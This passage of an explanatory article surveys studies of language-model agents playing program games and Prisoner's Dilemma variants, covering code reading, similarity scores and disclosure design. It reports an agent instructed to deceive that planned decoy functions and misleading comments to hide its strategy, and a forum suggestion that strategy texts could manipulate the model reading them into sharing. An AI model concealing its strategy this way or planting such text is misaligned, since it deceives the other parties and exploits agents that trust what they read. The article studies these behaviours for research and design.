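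Ben has a similar problem if he can't verify what Anna's program would have demanded had he not joined. Her present demand doesn't show this, so he has to know how her program would have responded to a different program from him. A surrogate goal might need less checking, because he could confirm the change of goal and leave the bargaining to the changed program. DiGiovanni lists this as an open question. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies SPIs based on commitments that the other side can verify only afterwards. It gives efficient methods for deciding whether an SPI exists in some cases, and proves that the problem is computationally hard in others.

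## What language-model agents do when they see code or are told whom they face

People designed nearly all the programs discussed so far. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can also write programs, read each other's code and state their reasons. Since 2025, researchers have had them play program games and simpler games in which they learn only a fact or two about the other player.

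### Models that write the programs

A model can't respond sensibly to another program unless it understands the code. To test this understanding, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini answered correctly for about 88% of the strategies when the code had no comments or strategy names, and for about 84% when random strings replaced every name. On the original code, the weaker Mistral Small answered correctly for only about 40%, which is worse than chance, but for about 80% when it reasoned step by step first.

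If o4-mini misjudged cooperators and defectors equally often, it would catch 88% of defectors and reject 12% of cooperators. At that rejection rate, an inspector has to catch only about 41% of disguised defectors to make disguise unprofitable. But nobody wrote these strategies to fool a reader, so o4-mini might catch a smaller share of defectors that were disguised.

In the main experiment, both players were Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each match went like this:

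1. Each model reads the program its opponent submitted last time, along with the results so far, and writes a plan in ordinary language.
2. It turns the plan into a Python program.
3. The two programs play a game against each other, and each can read the other's current code as it plays.
4. The models see the results and start again, for ten cycles in all.

One game was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for any coin but loses 2 whenever the opponent takes a coin of the player's colour.

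The models worked under three instructions. The first was simply to maximise their score. The cooperative instruction was to do so as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent, though they could defend themselves. The deceptive instruction was to consider misleading the opponent, and it included a reminder that the opponent would later see their code.

All three kinds of agent generally earned most against cooperative agents. The other two kinds exploited the cooperative agents only moderately. The deceptive agents didn't score much better than their opponents, and the plain score-maximisers did best in the Coin Game.

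The programs analysed each other's code most in the first cycle and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat. A ten-round match lets a program punish defection without reading any code, so this experiment is weaker evidence about one-shot program games than its design suggests. The models themselves, though, kept responding to the code they had read. GPT-4o, the judge, found only 9.9% of the later programs unrelated to the opponent's previous program.

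#### A deceptive plan

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner reproduce the plan and program of one deceptive agent from the Coin Game. The agent noticed that its opponent followed a fixed rule, so it could predict the opponent's next move and choose the best reply. It planned to hide this ability by using a decoy function that looked like a simple rule, bland names for the important functions and a misleading comment.

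The finished program has no decoy or comment, and keeps only the plan's bland names and some helper functions copied from the opponent. One likely reason is that the coding instructions forbade comments. The program tries each possible move, works out the opponent's reply and picks the move with the best result, which a careful reader could see in the code. GPT-4o judged many programs by deceptive agents to be attempts to mislead, but it had read the agents' plans as well as their code, so its counts may reflect the agents' intentions more than whether the programs would have fooled an opponent.

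The plan to predict the opponent relied on the opponent's code being readable and predictable, not on the deception.

#### Which instructions would spread

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put the average payoffs into a standard model of evolution to find out which kind of agent would spread. In the Coin Game, the score-maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable, so the result depended on the starting mix. "Deceptive" here refers to the agents' instructions, and a population of such agents might still cooperate a good deal.

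In a smaller experiment, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with programs similar to themselves. It wrote the two programs in each pair separately, so two CliqueBots would probably have failed to match. Over 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. The researchers also suggested in the prompt that the programs cooperate at the start and use tit for tat when in doubt, so it's unclear how much comparing code contributed.

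Moonshot AI and DeepSeek have since released newer models, and these results describe only the older ones.

### Writing a reply to the other's code

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had o4-mini read another agent's fixed program and write its own in reply. The model then received any error messages and a record of how the two programs played, and revised its program. After that, the roles swapped. At the end, the procedure kept whichever pair of programs earned the most in total.

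The method quickly found the best outcome in three small games where both players always receive the same payoff. In one, both get 11 if they choose the best pair of moves, but a mismatch can give them −30 each. Results were unstable on a harder task, in which two agents had to collect food together on a grid. The later programs did worse, and the procedure went back to those from the 16th step.

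None of these tasks gives an agent a reason to betray its partner. In its current form, the method also wouldn't produce cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The model sees the other side's code when it writes a program, but the finished program doesn't read that code. A program that can't read its opponent can't punish a defector, so DefectBot is always the best reply to it. The model would have to write conditional programs such as FairBot to produce cooperation.

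### Strategies in plain language

Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, replaces code with short strategy documents, written in ordinary language and read by a language model. He argues that programs have mostly been bad at analysing other programs, and notes that the top three entries in an open tournament in 2013 ignored their opponents' code and played randomly.

One strategy acts as dictator and either splits 60 units equally with the other or keeps them all. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both strategies' documents and decides which choice the dictator's document requires. Each strategy plays both roles against every strategy, including itself. The payoff is the logarithm of one plus the amount received, so the second 30 units add much less to the payoff than the first 30.

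Because each pair meets in both roles, their combined payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Sharing raises the other player's payoff by about five times as much as it lowers the sharer's own, compared with three times in the game used here.

| Strategy | Shares with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Mirror** | Anyone who would share with it | 59.1 |
| **Cooperation coalition** | Cooperators, except those who share too freely | 59.0 |
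| **Chivalry** | Anyone who would share with an unconditional sharer | 57.7 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | Strategies that follow a norm of reciprocity | 56.3 |
| **Anti-exploiter** | Strategies that seem cooperative or kind | 55.6 |
| **Universalizability** | Strategies whose copies would cooperate with each other | 55.6 |
| **Intelligence** | Strategies whose choices depend on the recipient | 52.9 |
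| **Generous** | Everyone | 48.1 |
| **Selfish** | No one | 40.4 |

The top three strategies all test conduct by considering how the other strategy would treat somebody. Anti-exploiter and Intelligence look for a general trait in the document and do worse. But small differences among only nine strategies are weak evidence, and the top two are just 0.05 points apart.

Cooperation coalition resembles PrudentBot, since it takes everything from strategies that share with everyone. Chivalry punishes any strategy that takes from such sharers. The two therefore take from each other, although each would share with a Mirror and punish a defector. Glass also simulated populations of the nine strategies under strong selection. In about 80% of the starting mixes, Cooperation coalition survived and Generous died out. In the rest, Chivalry and Generous survived together.

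When two Mirrors meet, mutual sharing and mutual taking are both consistent with their documents. Löb's theorem settles this question for FairBot, and a small chance of cooperating without looking settles it for the ε-grounded FairBot. Here, the referee chose sharing, but another referee could choose taking.

The referees mostly agreed. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer as Claude Opus 4.6 in 79 of the 81 cases, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 78, although another Claude model answered the eight cases that Fable 5's safety filters blocked. These recent models only interpreted strategies that somebody else had supplied, so the tournament doesn't show how they would play for themselves.

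A plain-language strategy can also try to manipulate its reader. One reader of *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, the forum post that announced the contest, predicted that the best entries would be texts that get any model reading them to share, whatever the dictator's own strategy required. The organiser replied that he reviewed entries by hand and rejected obvious attempts. That may be enough for a small tournament, but an agent that reads messages from strangers all day has nobody to screen them. FairBot doesn't have this weakness when it reads hostile code, because it only tries to prove facts about the code.

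### Playing against a "copy"

In other experiments, the models see no code or strategy. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play 20 rounds of a public goods game. Each player receives 10 points per round and can put any number of them into a common pool. The pool grows by 60% and the players split it equally, so contributing a point lowers a player's own payoff by 0.2 and raises the other's by 0.8.

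Some prompts described the opponent only as another AI agent. Others named the model itself as the opponent, so GPT-4o was told it would play GPT-4o. In fact, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The prompts also told the models to put collective welfare first, told them to put their own payoff first, or gave no such instruction.

The table shows how the average contribution changed when the prompt told the model that it was playing against itself. In the second study, the researchers reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's name every round, and no longer asked for reasons.

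| Model | Both "collective", first study | Both "collective", second study | Both "selfish", first study | Both "selfish", second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| **Qwen3** | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

In the first study, models with the selfish prompt gave more to a supposed copy, as one would expect from a selfish agent that thinks a copy will match its choice. (One sentence in the paper states that they gave less, but the table shows that they gave more.) Models with the collective prompt gave less to a supposed copy, which is harder to explain.

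Repetition may have made some models suspicious. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 remarked that it had received its seventh reminder of the rules and of whom it was playing. In the second study, the effects shrank and some reversed. The researchers had changed several things at once, so we can't tell which change was responsible. The effect of the label "copy" depended heavily on the rest of the prompt.

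Long and Teplica didn't use the label "human", so their results don't show whether models treat people differently from other models. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote in one explanation, however, that an AI opponent might think about strategy differently from a human one.

### Learning how similar the other agent is

All four of those models are now old. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tests newer ones, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with GPT-4o for comparison. Several are the smaller models in their families, so the largest may behave differently.

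The game was a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompt gave a made-up percentage for how similar the other agent's decision-making was to the model's own, and the researchers asked each model ten times at each percentage.

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. The response to similarity varied a great deal:

- Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.
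- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, even 100%.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in seven cases out of ten, and not at all at 100%.
- GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout, cooperating slightly more as similarity rose.

GPT-4o's behaviour is a reason not to assume that the 2025 results apply to newer models.

In this version of the game, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. A player who treats the percentage as the chance that the other player will switch moves when it does should therefore cooperate above 50%. The researchers then raised the benefit to the other player, which lowered the threshold to 20% or less. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma now cooperated almost fully above a point between 10% and 30%. Their cooperation therefore seems to depend on both similarity and payoffs, roughly as the theory suggests.

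The models' written reasoning agrees with their choices, though it may not reflect what actually produces them. The models mostly justified cooperation as the best way to raise their own score, and rarely mentioned total welfare. At high similarity, many argued that two similar agents would reach the same conclusion. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other agent's choice as outside its control, as a CDT agent would.

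#### Scores that mean nothing

The models were much worse at judging whether a score was relevant. Some prompts described a similarity score based on comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which have nothing to do with how anyone plays. Gemini and Claude responded to these scores much as they did to the others. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored them, but even they sometimes cooperated when the meaningless score was 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated in some cases when told only that a score existed but wasn't available.

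The researchers then replaced the invented scores with real ones for five of the models, using two methods. The first measured how often two models gave the same answers to a set of questions. In the second, each model read its opponent's answers and reasoning and estimated the similarity itself. The table shows the average payoff when the models played each other, on a scale where mutual defection is worth 1 and mutual cooperation 2.

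| Source of the score | Measured agreement | The models' own estimates |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral dilemmas** | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| **Personality questions** | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| **Problems like Newcomb's** | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| **Very hard exam questions** | 1.02 | 1.62 |

On the exam questions, the models' answers differed widely, yet the models judged themselves similar and cooperated. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* treats this as a warning that models overestimate similarity. That's a fair worry, but exam answers also depend on knowledge, and two models that differ in knowledge can still play a simple game alike. The more worrying result is that scores based on coin tosses also led to cooperation.

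#### Working out the type from play

A model may also identify an opponent from its moves. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) follows a model's reasoning in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where the prompt names neither the game nor the opponent's strategy. In an example game, the opponent always cooperates, and once the model concludes this, the probability that it will defect rises sharply. The model is treating a CooperateBot as PrudentBot would, but a single example doesn't show how often this happens.

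### Why the theory fits these agents imperfectly

The theory of program games assumes that an agent's code determines what it does and that others can analyse the code. A language model's behaviour depends on its *weights*, the billions of numbers adjusted in training. Anyone who has the file can read them, but Lin and colleagues explain why another agent can't make much use of them. The file is very large, and the numbers have no fixed meaning, because a network's internal units can be reordered without changing what it does. Two networks can therefore behave identically even though their weights look completely different.

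Agents with the same weights don't always behave the same way either. In the public goods game, a single instruction made the same model more or less generous. According to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, an exact copy must have the same model, numerical precision, surrounding software and prompt. Anna's and Ben's agents will rarely meet this standard, because different people instruct them.

Simulation has the same problem. If Ben wants to run Anna's agent, he needs its prompt, stored records and whatever its tools would return, as well as its weights. Anna may have good reasons to keep these private. For example, her prompt might contain the highest price she would pay.

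Unlike ordinary programs, however, many language-model agents run on the same few popular models, so an agent can often guess that another resembles it without seeing any code. The guess is useful only if the resemblance extends to the decision at hand. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* cites an experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which cooperation varied with whether the models expected the other player to reason as they did, not with whether the two players shared a model.

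Even an accurate measure of how often two agents agree doesn't show whether one would switch moves if the other did. Suppose Anna's and Ben's agents each cooperate 90% of the time, independently of each other. They make the same move 82% of the time, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. But if Anna's agent defects, Ben's is still 90% likely to cooperate, so she gains 1 by defecting. Cooperating would be better for her only if Ben's chance of cooperating would fall by more than a third if she defected, and here it wouldn't fall at all. A TDT agent that knew this would defect, but a model would cooperate if it took 82% as the chance that Ben's agent would switch when Anna's did.

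The results on labels also conflict with a prediction of the theory. If any agent can carry a label and still make any move, the label should have no effect in equilibrium, and everyone should defect. Yet many of the models cooperated based only on a number in the prompt. This doesn't refute the theorem, which describes designers who have already adjusted to each other, because these models hadn't yet met opponents that exploit such labels. If Anna learned that Ben's agent cooperates with anything labelled "95% similar", she could give a defector that label and get 3 while he gets −1.

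### What designers should disclose

Someone who deploys an agent has to decide what other agents may learn about it, and what it should learn about them.

The best argument for disclosure is that most of the newer models defect against strangers. Their average payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma was close to 1 without information about similarity, and about 1.73 with similarity scores based on moral dilemmas. The highest average, 1.80, came when models estimated similarity from each other's explanations of their answers to personality questions. This was about as good as binding contracts had done in earlier tests. Regulators and security teams can also inspect readable code, a further advantage that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner emphasise.

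Showing agents each other's code has little downside when they have the same goal. Lin and colleagues justify showing the full code partly on the grounds that no agent gains by deceiving a partner who wants the same outcome. An agent may still choose badly if it misreads its partner, but the partner has no reason to exploit it.

When interests conflict, disclosure can hurt the agent that is easier to predict. In the Coin Game, one agent followed a fixed rule that its opponent could read and use to work out its next move. An agent whose code shows that it gives in to demands also invites larger ones. Similarity scores can also help one side at the other's expense. Suppose Anna's agent runs on GPT-5.4 mini and Ben's on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and both agents are told that they are 100% similar. If the models behave as they did in the experiments, Anna's agent defects and Ben's cooperates, so she gets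 3 and he gets −1. Without the score, both agents would have defected, and Anna and Ben would each have got 0.

Where cooperation would amount to collusion, designers should reveal as little as possible to agents about each other. This is hard because an agent may recognise a familiar model's style even if nobody names the model.

A model's name is probably the worst thing to disclose on its own. It is easy to fake, it doesn't reveal the prompt, and disclosing it in the public goods game changed behaviour in unexpected directions. It is much better to disclose a short program that makes the agent's final decision, provided the other side can verify that the program is in control. The agent can then keep its weights and most of its prompt private. If a score is the only practical option, a third party should calculate it from situations like the one the agents will face, using their actual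 prompts. The score should measure whether one agent's choice changes with the other's, not just how often they agree.

Ben's agent can also treat the other side's documents as evidence about what that side will do, but it shouldn't follow instructions in them. It should ignore a similarity score unless it knows who calculated it and how. The tests with coin tosses suggest that some models won't do this unless their designers train or instruct them to.

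Designers can check much of this before deployment by running the agent with and without the information they plan to share, and then against opponents built to exploit that information. Such tests can be cheap; Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner spent less than $50 on all their experiments.
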